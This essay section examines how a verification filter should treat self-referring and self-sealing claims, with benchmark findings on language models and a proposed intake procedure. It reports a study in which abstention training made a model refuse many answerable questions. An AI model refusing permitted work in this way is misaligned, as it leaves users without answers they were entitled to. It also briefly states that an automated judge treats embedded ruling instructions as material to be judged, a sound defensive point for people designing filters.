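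Real conspirators do hide evidence. In *Conspiracy Theories*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009) argue that conspiracy theories have a "self-sealing quality", because believers can treat an official rebuttal as one more move by the plotters. But they grant that some of these theories were true. Republican officials bugged the Democrats' offices at the Watergate, and the CIA gave people LSD in the 1950s while investigating mind control. Sunstein and Vermeule also consider it sensible to distrust official accounts in closed societies, and they note that some philosophers see nothing wrong with resisting contrary evidence if the believer thinks conspirators are planting it.

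Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, defends conspiracy theories more broadly, arguing that people often conspire, that the public often benefits when somebody exposes them, and that bad conspiracy theories are worth tolerating for the sake of good ones, just as bad scientific theories are. This argument doesn't require believers to ignore counterevidence. *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* holds that believers may expect to meet some planted evidence, but that this expectation can't justify resisting all counterevidence.

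The size of the justified resistance can be worked out. Return to the leak, at a probability of 0.2, and suppose that an honest investigation would always uncover it. If there was a leak, Acme had a one-in-ten chance of corrupting the investigators. They now report that they found nothing. This report had a probability of 0.1 if Acme hid a leak and 1 if it didn't, so the probability of a leak becomes

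0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024.

The believer is right that if there was a leak, the investigators must be corrupt. The theory is still consistent with the evidence, but the report has made the leak about eight times less likely. A second investigation with the same result lowers the probability of a leak to about 0.0025, provided that Acme would have had to corrupt each team separately.

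Sunstein and Vermeule describe this widening in the theory that US officials carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001. To keep believing it, a person must conclude that the official commission, congressional leaders, the FBI and the media either took part in the plot or were fooled by it. Someone who distrusts all of these has few grounds left for believing anything else about public affairs.

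If Acme controlled the regulator and had a nine-in-ten chance of corrupting its investigators, their report would lower the probability only from 0.2 to about 0.18. The believer's resistance would then be reasonable, but it would be justified by evidence about the regulator, which the accusation alone does not provide.

### Warnings that others will disagree

A speaker can also try to weaken objections without counting them as support. *Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) examines statements of the form "My opponents will tell you that q, but I say p." Begby argues that if it is rational to accept the speaker's word for p, it is also rational to accept the warning. When the opponents later assert q, the listener already expects it, so the assertion should have little effect. The averaging rule alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with such a warning, because the warning makes objections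 count for nothing rather than as support, as a self-sealing claim would.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning is evidence of disagreement, which the listener should take into account immediately. If a passer-by says it is 2 PM but warns that others may say 4 PM, the listener has less reason to trust the answer than if the passer-by had only said 2 PM. A law professor who predicts that television pundits will disagree may deserve more trust than they do, but the reason is the professor's expertise, which would outweigh the pundits' opinions even without the warning.

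Butzer reports that Begby's later defense concerns a listener who has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. In an example with invented numbers, the listener starts undecided about p, expects Smith to be right 90 percent of the time and a stranger like Jones 60 percent, and treats their errors as independent.

| What the listener hears | Probability of p afterwards |
|---|---|
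| Smith asserts p | 0.90 |
| Jones then denies p | 0.86 |
| Or: Smith asserts p and reliably warns that Jones will deny it | 0.86 |
| Jones then denies p, as predicted | 0.86 |

Jones's denial has no effect in the last row, as Begby says it shouldn't, but only because the listener has already taken it into account. The warning made the listener do this earlier but didn't change the result. The result would be different if Smith gave a reason to think Jones unreliable, for instance that Jones works for the other side. A verifier can check that further claim about Jones.

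Another critic, Thomas Kelly, objected that on Begby's view a listener's conclusion could depend on which of two experts spoke first. Butzer considers this a weak argument against Begby, who doubts that the order of evidence never matters. The objection is strong for a verifier, though, because if the first document could cancel the effect of all the later ones, two copies of a verifier that retrieved the same documents in different orders could return different verdicts.

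### Removing the clause that interprets dissent

All this suggests a rule for an input filter:

1. Before looking at any evidence, name an observation that would lower belief in the claim.
2. Remove any clause that fixes in advance what disagreement shows. Keep plain predictions that somebody will disagree.
3. Assess what remains. If denials turn up, estimate from other evidence how likely they would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

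Because of the objection from Duhem and Quine, the first step asks what would lower belief in the claim rather than what would refute it. A clean water sample doesn't prove that there is no leak, but it should make a leak less likely. Naming the observation in advance also prevents the kind of reinterpretation that rescued the prediction for 1874.

| Claim | Observation that would lower belief | What remains | Decision |
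|---|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who disputes this claim thereby confirms it" | None that anyone can justify | Nothing | Decline |
| "The Acme plant hid a chemical leak, and anyone who denies it is part of the cover-up" | Clean samples from several laboratories | "The Acme plant hid a chemical leak" | Verify the remainder |
| "Nixon's campaign staff organized the Watergate break-in, and the White House will deny it" | Evidence that the burglars worked for somebody else | The whole claim | Verify both parts |

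A defender of the sealed claim might answer the first question by conceding that silence would lower belief in the claim. The defender would then have to explain why people would dispute the claim more often if it were true than if it were false. The claim is only about disputes over itself, so it gives no basis for an explanation. Once the filter removes the clause about disputes, the verifier has nothing to assess.

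The Watergate claim is true and correctly predicted opposition, but a filter that refused every claim mentioning its own critics would have excluded it. Under the rule, the prediction that the White House would deny involvement stays in as an ordinary forecast. When that forecast comes true, the verifier should give little credit to the claim that the White House was involved, since an innocent White House would have denied it too. The evidence of involvement came from other facts, such as the arrest in June 1972 of a burglar who was the security coordinator of Nixon's re-election committee.

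The third step allows denials to count again because removing a clause can discard something true. Some stroke patients can't recognize that an arm is paralyzed, a condition called anosognosia, and their denial is part of the diagnosis. But people with healthy arms also deny being paralyzed, so a doctor first asks the patient to raise the arm. A verifier should likewise establish the facts that would make a denial suspicious before treating it as suspicious.

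The filter must report what it removed, because a verdict on the remainder may not hold for the original claim. If Acme did hide a leak, but one honest employee denies it out of ignorance, the remainder is true and the full claim is false.

A writer can also split a claim that counts objections as support into two submissions, such as "The Acme plant hid a chemical leak" and "Only people in Acme's pay deny that it hid a leak." Both are ordinary claims that need no editing. The verifier can check the second against payment records, but until it has, it shouldn't let that claim affect how it weighs denials of the first. It also shouldn't assume the leak happened when checking the second claim, because the two claims would then support each other. An automated judge should likewise treat text that tells it how to rule as material to be judged, never as an instruction.

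These clauses are harder to find than to remove because their wording varies. "Critics, all of whom have taken Acme's money, disagree" has the same effect as "anyone who denies it is part of the cover-up" but shares hardly any words with it. A list of phrases will miss such variants, so a person or a language model has to read each claim, and either can overlook a clause or cut a harmless one.

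## What language models do with self-referring claims

Filters for ordinary language often rely on a language model to read each claim, and some also let the model give the verdict. Since 2024, researchers have tested models on several kinds of self-referring claim. Small models often called circular claims contradictory when they were solvable. Models trained to reason at length tended to keep trying to answer questions that have no answer.

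### Sentences that describe themselves

A program can check the word-count claim instantly, but early tests suggested that such claims were hard for language models. For *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024), Thrush, Moore and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of self-describing sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in their endings, which make one true and the other false. For example, "The number of words in this sentence is" can end in "nine", which is true, or in "eight", which is false because it leaves out the last word. The researchers had models judge whether each sentence was true, and separately measured which ending a model assigned a higher probability.

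On the true-or-false test, where guessing would score 50 percent, untrained crowd workers scored 89 to 93 percent, depending on the scoring method, and GPT-4 scored 59 to 66 percent. No other model consistently did better than chance.

Self-reference was only part of the difficulty. The researchers replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" in 95 of the pairs and put the sentence in question underneath. Most models still scored near chance. GPT-4 improved by 1 to 12 points, but only the largest gain was clearly more than noise. The models mostly failed at tasks such as counting words and locating letters, which a filter can give to an ordinary program.

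Thrush and colleagues collected these scores by January 2024, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for current models. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still cites the near-chance result in its review of earlier work.

### Knights and knaves

The most common tests of claims about truth are puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Quillan says "Henry is a knave", then Quillan is a knight exactly when Henry is a knave, so each puzzle is a system of claims about one another's truth. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a puzzle with five speakers:

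- Quillan: "Henry is a knave."
- Thorsten: "Eurydice is a knight or Quillan is a knave."
- Victoria: "Eurydice is not a knave."
- Eurydice: "Victoria is a knight and Victoria is a knave."
- Henry: "Henry is a knight or Quillan is a knight."

Eurydice's statement contradicts itself, so she is a knave, and so is Victoria, who vouches for her. If Quillan were a knight, Henry would be a knave, but then Henry's statement would be true, and knaves can't make true statements. Quillan is therefore a knave, and Henry and Thorsten are knights. The puzzle has exactly one solution even though Henry's statement is partly about his own truthfulness.

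*Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) found that every model it tested struggled with puzzles of this kind. Most of the better models' mistakes were in working out what follows when a statement is false. Evaluators still use the puzzles, as in *GardenBench* (2026), a set of tests its developers run on models daily.

Scores on these puzzles can't show whether circularity causes the errors, because the puzzles differ in difficulty but are all circular. Every speaker talks about some speaker's honesty, so in a finite group, following the statements from person to person must eventually lead back to someone already reached.

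Models also make mistakes about truth when the claims are not circular. In an example from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), Shaunda lies, Fletcher says that Shaunda lies, Jaymie says that Fletcher lies, Millie says that Jaymie lies, and Gwenn says that Millie tells the truth. So Fletcher, Millie and Gwenn are truthful and Jaymie lies, but Mistral Large concluded that Gwenn was not truthful.

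### Solvable circles that models call contradictory

Bae separated circularity from difficulty by giving each circular system two twins with the same solution. The main test used 56 systems of four to six claims, each with exactly one consistent assignment. In the grounded twin, constants replace the references that close the circles, with values taken from that assignment. The constraint twin restates the conditions as a list of "or" conditions on bits and doesn't mention truth at all. Applied to the three-claim cycle, the method could give:

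| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Circular | A: "B is true." B: "C is false." C: "A is false and B is true." |
| Grounded twin | A: "B is true." B: "C is false." C: "The constant FALSE and the constant TRUE are both the case." |
| Constraint twin | "At least one of these holds: bit A equals 0, bit B equals 1", and six more conditions of this kind |

In the grounded twin, C is false from the start, which makes B true and then A true.

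Each prompt defined the four labels from the first section, with "inconsistent" for "no consistent value", and asked for brief reasoning and then a label. Every system in the main test has a solution, so "inconsistent" was always wrong. Bae ran four models whose weights anyone can download. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded twin | "Inconsistent": constraint twin | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded twin | Correct: constraint twin |
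|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on circular systems than on their grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than on the constraint twins. The first gap ranged from 57 points for Gemma to 12 for Qwen and the smaller Llama. The smaller Llama's gap could be due to chance, because that model also called many grounded twins inconsistent.

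Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the gap, because every model gave the circular systems a higher probability per word than their grounded twins. When Bae compared the circular systems with grounded versions to which each model gave about the same probability, the gap was 37.1 points. This comparison adds less than it seems to, because most of the matched versions were the grounded twins themselves. The word "true" doesn't explain the gap either, since it was 29.9 points when the prompts described true and false statements and 32.1 when they described switches that were on or off.

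The constraint twins were the hardest version but received the fewest "inconsistent" verdicts, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the error. However, the models also missed more real contradictions when the claims were worded as constraints. Bae's full set of 144 systems includes 36 with no consistent assignment. The models correctly called these inconsistent 64 percent of the time in circular form but only 16 percent of the time as constraints. Restating circular claims as constraints therefore made "inconsistent" verdicts rarer but not reliable, which is a good reason to give the constraints to a solver instead of a model.

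About two in three of the models' "inconsistent" verdicts on circular systems were wrong, which matters to anyone designing a filter that relies on them. The models gave this verdict to 64 percent of the systems without a solution, but also to 43 percent of those with at least one, and three quarters of the systems had a solution.

Individual verdicts were also unstable. When Bae ran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 kept the same label, even though the models always chose the most likely next word. Small rounding differences between batches changed the reasoning. The gap between circular systems and grounded twins remained, but a verifier that queries such a model only once may return a different verdict depending on what else the computer is processing.

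#### A smaller test in plainer wording

Bae also wrote 64 items that sound more natural. Half were liar and truth-teller sentences, and the rest were self-referring sentences with exactly one consistent truth value. In the second group, the models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 percentage points more often when the sentence was ungrounded in Kripke's sense than when it was grounded.

Most of that gap came from sentences whose only consistent value is false, such as "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." Qwen labeled every liar, truth-teller and grounded sentence correctly but called all eight sentences of this type inconsistent. It apparently treated a sentence that contradicts itself, which is false, as one that can be neither true nor false. On sentences whose only consistent value was true, the gap was just 9.4 points, and the smaller Llama accounted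 for all of it. The test is therefore weak evidence that groundedness itself matters, but it shows a mistake that a filter's instructions could warn a model about.

### Measurements inside the models

Bae also looked for the correct answer inside each model before it wrote anything. At every layer, a model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Bae recorded these lists for 64 true arithmetic statements and 64 false ones, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", and subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The difference is a direction along which true statements tend to score higher. Bae then scored each test question along this direction.

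Among the grounded twins, a randomly chosen question whose answer was "true" scored higher than one whose answer was "false" 69 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model. The figure was 44 to 51 percent for circular systems, which is about chance, and 52 to 60 percent for constraint twins, which is hardly better, although constraint twins rarely received "inconsistent" verdicts. Bae concludes that the error requires both claims about truth and a value that the model has not settled.

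This explanation fits the averages, but Bae did not alter the internal states to see whether the verdicts changed, and a model may store a value in a form that the measurement misses. The score also predicted individual verdicts poorly. In Qwen and the larger Llama, the circular questions that the models called "inconsistent" had lower scores than the rest, but in Gemma they had higher scores.

Three other predictions failed. Bae expected circular systems to cause larger changes in a model's last layers and to spread its attention more widely over the prompt. Neither happened in the pooled results, where attention was very slightly more concentrated. Bae also expected the constraint twins to resemble the grounded twins internally, but on the truth score they resembled the circular systems.

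Bae trained a classifier on 15 internal measurements to identify which member of a pair was circular. It was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same model. When Bae trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, it was right for 96 percent of pairs in the larger Llama and 88 percent in Qwen, but 38 percent in the smaller Llama and 13 percent in Gemma. A runtime alarm for circular claims built on some models could therefore be wrong more often than right on another.

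### Benchmarks made only of paradoxes

A model that answers "paradox" whenever a claim about truth leads back to itself would be right about every liar sentence, but about only 36 of the 144 systems above, or 25 percent. A benchmark that contains only paradoxes can't distinguish this shortcut from real analysis, because both would get full marks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaSuite*, built such a benchmark. They started with 60 well-known paradoxes, had GPT-4o generate thousands more, and kept 1,917 after screening. Many of these, such as the puzzle of when a shrinking heap of grain stops being a heap, don't involve claims about truth. Half of a model's identification score depends on whether it finds a contradiction, and a quarter depends on each of two proofs, one assuming the statement is true and the other assuming it is false. A separate score covers the model's explanation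 of where the paradox comes from.

| Model | Identification | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 77 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | 70 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 27 |

The screening was meant to ensure that every item is a paradox. If it succeeded, a program that always printed "contradiction" and proved nothing would score 50 on identification, close to Llama-3.1-8B's score.

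The scoring can also penalise a reasonable answer. One item is the question of whether an omnipotent being can create a task that it cannot complete. A model replied that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible, so there is no contradiction. The model received 25 out of 100 for identification because its verdict and its second proof counted as wrong. Its explanation, which contained the same argument, received full marks.

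Chen and colleagues then trained models on 1,000 of the paradoxes. They rewarded reasoning steps that a solver had confirmed and heavily penalised any answer that denied a contradiction. Qwen2.5-7B's identification score rose from 60 to 80 and its explanation score from 43 to 69. The better explanations suggest that the model learned something about paradoxes, but the penalty may also have made it more likely to call ordinary sentences paradoxical. The test set includes reworded paradoxes, but Chen and colleagues describe no sentences that merely look paradoxical, so the test can't settle this.

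Bae recommends adding solvable circular claims and matching grounded claims to such benchmarks. *SATBench* (2025) similarly includes both solvable and unsolvable problems among its 2,100 story-based logic puzzles. If a model says that a story's conditions are compatible, it must give values that satisfy them all. The same requirement would suit circular claims, since a program can immediately check a proposed assignment of truth values.

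### Long reasoning and failure to abstain

A verifier given the truth-teller should report that nothing determines whether it is true. The most closely related large body of evidence concerns questions that lack a necessary fact, such as a word problem that omits a price needed for the answer. Reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, do worse on these questions than one might expect.

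*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much on questions missing a premise as on well-defined ones. They often identified the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Models without reasoning training gave short answers and identified the gap quickly.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and found that reasoning training made them worse at declining to answer. When one model, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its ability to abstain stayed the same on one set of problems and got worse on another.

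The problem persisted as of September 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they reasoned at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Comparisons with ordinary versions of the same models again suggested that the reasoning training was the cause. Rewarding the models for shorter reasoning improved abstention, so the problem is at least partly correctable.

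Long output is a poor sign of paradox, however, because models also get stuck on hard problems that have answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that on hard problems a small model, Nemotron-4B, either answered within 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) and was right 88 percent of the time, or ran for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6 percent of the time. Some models end up repeating the same text. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces these loops to points where the reasoning gets stuck, after which each repetition makes the next more likely. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found loops in every reasoning model it tested when the models generated text with little or no randomness. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family.

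Bae ran the four models without randomness and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen, the most accurate, reached the limit on 11 percent of prompts and the smaller Llama on 5 percent, while the other two never did. A verifier should record responses that reach the limit as "declined", like the timeouts discussed earlier.

Training a model to abstain more often can make it refuse too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Abstention training raised one 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstentions from 36 to 89 percent, but afterwards the model attempted only 44 percent of the answerable questions. The original model had answered 43 percent of the questions that the trained one wrongly declined. Part of this over-refusal arose because the training taught the model to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark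 also accepted answers from memory. Even so, every filter involves the same tradeoff between admitting bad claims and refusing good ones.

A model can also abstain for a bad reason, so *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) scores a model's explanation separately from its decision to abstain. Scoring them separately would also catch a verifier that declined to rule on both the liar and the truth-teller but wrongly called the truth-teller contradictory as well.

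### Models that predict or review their own answers

To judge the claim "The verifier will reject this claim", a model would have to predict its own verdict. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) found that models predict their own responses badly, including whether they will refuse a request. When asked for factual questions that they would get wrong, nearly all the models proposed questions that they could answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed a question about the official 2018 value of the gravitational constant, predicting that it would get a digit wrong, and then answered correctly. Even with better self-prediction, a verifier with only two verdicts couldn't judge the rejection claim correctly. But poor self-prediction also affects harmless claims such as "This verifier declines most questions about medicine", which a filter should check against the verifier's log.

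Another tempting design has the model review its own verdict several times. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested repeated review on 144 sequences of ordinary tasks, including arithmetic and programming. Three inexpensive models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, revised their answers over ten rounds. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round.

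Without a check, the amount of text that changed between versions fell by 55 percent from the first two rounds to rounds six and seven (84 percent for Claude, 59 for GPT-4o-mini and 37 for Gemini). After the outside check, it rose by 28 percent.

DeVilling interprets the decline in editing as a structural limit on self-correction, but the decline alone isn't enough evidence, because a correct answer should stop changing and the instructions told the models not to add new information. The more useful finding is that accuracy on arithmetic and programming stayed level or fell slightly as the models revised without an outside check. DeVilling reports no matching accuracy figures for the sequences with a check, so it is unclear whether the increased editing improved the answers. For a circular claim, the check could be a solver's result, which would give the model more than its own previous text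 to work from.

### From small models to frontier models

Bae's results show that some models confuse circularity with contradiction, and that a benchmark needs solvable circles to reveal this. They don't show how often the strongest current models make this mistake, and Bae notes that closed models and models specialised for reasoning may behave differently. The other studies don't show it either, because their strongest models, such as o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind those of late 2026, and none of the studies compared solvable circles with grounded twins.

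The results don't support a simple extrapolation by model size. The larger Llama had a bigger gap between circular systems and grounded twins than the smaller one, mainly because it was much better on the twins, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen did better than both Llamas. Qwen's result suggests that the error becomes rarer as models reason more accurately. A frontier model that can run code could also avoid the error entirely by running a program that tries every assignment.

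Small models still matter to filter designers because a filter reads every incoming claim, which gives operators an incentive to use a cheap model for it even if a stronger one does the verification. Bae's error rates are a direct reason for caution about such a filter. Operators who plan to use a frontier model instead should test it on the circular systems and their twins, with the same prompts and tools that the filter will use.

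## An intake procedure that keeps legitimate self-description

Some language models misclassify solvable circular claims as contradictory, so a filter should use a model mainly to identify what a claim refers to and leave as much of the remaining work as possible to ordinary programs. The procedure below does this, and it sends harmless self-description to the verifier before any circularity test can wrongly reject it.

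1. Find out what each part of the claim refers to. If the context doesn't settle this, send the claim back.
2. If the whole claim is about its own wording, admit it and have an ordinary program check it.
3. If it is about the verifier's fixed properties or past actions, admit it and check it against records, or have an outside checker do so.
4. If it mentions truth, or a verdict that is still to come, draw the dependency graph and apply a structural test or a solver.
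5. Remove any clause that fixes in advance what disagreement shows.
6. Return one of four outcomes, with the reason.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Admit | The verifier may judge the claim |
| Reject | The claim has no consistent value or more than one, or its form is one that the filter bans |
| Send back | The author has to supply something that only the author knows |
| Decline | The filter found no such fault, but the verifier couldn't give a correct or useful verdict |

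Admitting a claim doesn't mean that it is true. For example, the procedure admits "This sentence has nine words", and the verifier then finds it false. The other three outcomes don't mean that a claim is false.

### Finding what a claim refers to

The later steps sort claims by subject, which the wording alone often doesn't reveal. For example, "Claim 4071 is false" refers to itself only if it appears in row 4071.

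Automated fact-checkers have a similar first stage. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system that prepares chatbot answers for checking. A language model first drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims opinions from the rest. It then looks for ambiguous wording, such as "They will update the policy next year", and resolves it only if readers of the surrounding text would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops it. Finally, it splits the remaining text into claims that make sense alone, with brackets around anything it inferred, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a prompt with similar rejection labels, "No verifiable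 claim" and "Cannot be decontextualized".

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other systems on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Human annotators judged that 63 percent of the sentences contained a factual claim, and Claimify's results matched theirs for 92 percent of sentences. Another system, DnD, extracted claims from 97 percent of the sentences that had none. VeriScore did so for only 2 percent but missed about a third of the sentences that contained a claim.

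They also propose a practical test, under which a claim's missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. Suppose John Smith says on a podcast that he supports government regulation of electric vehicles, and a system shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. By that test, a filter must always resolve what "this claim" refers to, since the same words can be true in one place and paradoxical in another.

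In *TriQua* (2026), a model reads a claim without its source and lists the "pointers", words that refer to something outside the claim. If the source explains a pointer, the claim should have included that explanation. If the source is equally vague, the claim passes. An intake filter should add the explanations the source provides and ask the author about the pointers it leaves vague. The filter also needs a separate check for circularity, because the liar sentence would probably pass this one: "this sentence" refers to nothing outside the sentence.

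A verifier doesn't always need to send an ambiguous claim back. In January 2025, Kleros, an online service that pays jurors to settle disputes, adopted rules for questions about real-world events. Under these rules, which 0xAlex proposed in *KIP-72 Court Proposal on Ethereum*, jurors answer an ambiguous question if all its interpretations lead to the same answer. One example is the question of which party won the Czech elections of October 2012. Two elections took place that month, but the Social Democrats won both. If different parties had won, and neither reading was clearly more reasonable, jurors would have had to refuse to answer. A verifier can follow the same rule when a claim has only a few readings.

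### Direct checks come before structural tests

A carelessly written program would draw an arrow from the word-count claim to itself, and a ban on cycles would then reject the claim. The procedure avoids this by checking wording and records first.

The program that counts the words must run on the original text. If an editor changes "This sentence has five words" to "This sentence contains exactly five words", the new sentence has six words and is false. Claimify's bracketed additions would cause the same problem. The filter should therefore store information about references in notes beside the claim, without changing the claim's text.

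A claim may skip the structural test only if every part of it is self-description. The sentence "This sentence has eight words and is false" does have eight words, so its truth depends only on the words "is false", which makes it a version of the liar paradox. If "eight" is changed to "nine", the first half is false, so the whole sentence is false and there is no paradox. A filter that admitted every sentence containing a word count would admit both versions.

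For claims about the verifier's properties, the filter needs a record that could settle the claim, such as a deployment log. Naming something real isn't enough. *ContextClaim* (2026) studied systems that look up the things a claim mentions before deciding whether it is checkable. In an analysis of two of them, 27 percent of the wrongly accepted claims were opinions or calls to action that named real entities. A filter could wrongly accept "This verifier is the fairest on the market" for the same reason. Checking claims against good records can work very well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, reports that VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with companies' filings and passes them to a solver, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92.

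Reliability isn't a fixed property in this sense. The claim "Whatever this verifier accepts is true" is about the truth of every claim the verifier will ever accept, possibly including this one, so it belongs in the structural test.

### Testing what remains

For the structural test, the filter draws a graph with the usual arrows for mentions of truth. It must also draw an arrow to any claim whose future verdict is mentioned, because otherwise the rejection claim would have no arrows.

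The procedure should let a claim refer only to claims already on file or in the same batch. Otherwise somebody could submit "The sentence on the back is true" today, when it is harmless, and complete the paradox tomorrow by submitting the sentence on the back. General claims such as "Everything Jones says is true" need a cut-off date for the same reason.

Claims with no path to a cycle pass immediately. The filter can apply the stratification test to the others, but that test refuses the three-claim cycle and admits the truth-teller, so a solver is better for small groups. With a solver, the filter admits any claim that has exactly one possible value. If the answer depends on unchecked facts, as with Nixon and Dean, the verifier checks those facts before the filter runs the solver. If the solver runs out of time, the filter declines the claims. It also declines any claim on a cycle that passes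 through a future verdict, because the claim's truth then depends on what the verifier does with it.

The filter removes clauses about dissent late in the procedure because this step requires a person or a language model to read closely, and the less demanding steps have already dealt with many claims. This is also the only step in which the filter edits a claim without asking the author. After a cut, the remaining text must go through the earlier steps again, in case a word such as "it" no longer refers to anything.

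### The specimens

| Claim | Step that decides | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count claim | 2 | Admit | A program can count the words |
| Version claim | 3 | Admit | The deployment record shows the version |
| Liar | 4 | Reject | No consistent value |
| Truth-teller | 4 | Reject | Two possible values, and no fact that favors either |
| Curry claim | 4 | Reject | No consistent value |
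| Three-claim cycle | 4 | Admit all three | One consistent assignment: A and B true, C false |
| Rejection claim | 4 | Decline | Both "true" and "false" would be wrong; an outside checker can judge it later from the log |
| Sealed claim | 5 | Decline | Nothing remains after the filter removes the clause about dissent |

These results assume that step 4 uses a solver. A service that can't run one could ban all cycles instead, but it would then also reject the three-claim cycle.

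The procedure sends none of the specimens back, because it is clear what each refers to. Real submissions are less clear. For example, a user who writes "This claim is false" under somebody else's post probably means the post.

### Rewording a claim to save it

Three kinds of rewording can save many of the claims that the procedure would otherwise refuse.

| Method | Original | Problem | New wording |
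|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "This manual has 80 pages, and everything in it is true", printed in the manual | The second half covers the sentence itself | "The manual has 80 pages" and "Everything else in the manual is true" |
| Dating | "The verifier rejects every claim that mentions Acme" | The sentence mentions Acme, so it covers its own verdict | "Version 3 of the verifier rejected every claim mentioning Acme that it received on 1 May" |
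| Stating the content | "This claim is false", posted under "The Acme plant uses mercury" | Read alone, it is a liar | "The Acme plant does not use mercury" |

Splitting the sentence lets the verifier check the page count separately from the rest. The word "else" then removes the circularity while changing little. If something else in the manual is false, the original sentence was already false. If everything else is true and the page count is right, the original could consistently be true or false, like the truth-teller, while the new wording is true.

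Splitting a claim that contains "this sentence" can change what the phrase refers to. Cutting "This sentence has eight words and is false" in two produces "This sentence has eight words", which is false because it has five. The filter must replace the phrase with a fixed name for the original, such as "claim 12", before it splits the claim. Even this doesn't guarantee that splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth, and *SoK* found no criterion in the literature that does. The survey also warns that a rewrite can preserve truth and still lose what the original implied. For example, "The leak came to light and the manager resigned" suggests that one event led to the other, but the two halves don't suggest this when checked separately.

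Dating works because the verifier can look up past verdicts, but the date must be earlier than the submission. The sentence about 1 May still covers itself if it is submitted on 1 May. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks its reviewers to check that questions use absolute dates, such as "September 26, 2021", instead of phrases like "in this century". Its default time zone is UTC, which matters for a verdict returned near midnight.

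Adding a date can also make a claim easy to check by changing which verdict it is about. Suppose the filter rewrites "The verifier will reject this claim" as "Version 3 of the verifier rejected this claim on 1 May", where "this claim" still means the original. If version 3 did return "false" on that date, the dated sentence is true. But if version 4 receives the original today and declines to give a verdict, the original is false, because the verifier didn't reject it.

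The filter should propose new wording and let the author decide whether it has the intended meaning, because only the author knows whether a complaint about the verifier was about last month's results or the result about to arrive. Rewording can't fix a liar sentence if its author meant it to refer to itself, because it has no other content to state.

Betting and forecasting sites are careful about rewording questions because people have already staked money or reputations on the old text. Polymarket, a large prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, may clarify a question after trading begins. Under its rules, a clarification cannot "change the fundamental intent of the question". Metaculus warns that clarifications that significantly change an open question can harm some forecasters' scores, so it prefers to clarify early or to add detail where there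 was none.

### How markets and oracles treat such questions

Some operators restrict self-reference. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* lists "Market is self-referential" among the reasons for excluding a market from its rankings and ending its creator's bonuses, although a valuable market may keep its subsidies. Under AskMagnus' stricter *Guidance for Running a Market*, markets are typically rejected if they "Are self-referential".

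A verifier doesn't need rules as broad as these. "Will this market have 50 traders by Friday?" is self-description that anybody can check, but traders can make it come true by trading. *Augur* (2015), the white paper of a blockchain-based market, gives the more worrying example of bets on whether anyone appointed to report the market's results will fail to report. Such a person could buy enough "Yes" shares cheaply and then deliberately stay silent. Nobody can change the number of words in "This sentence has five words" by betting on it, so a verifier has no similar reason to refuse that claim.

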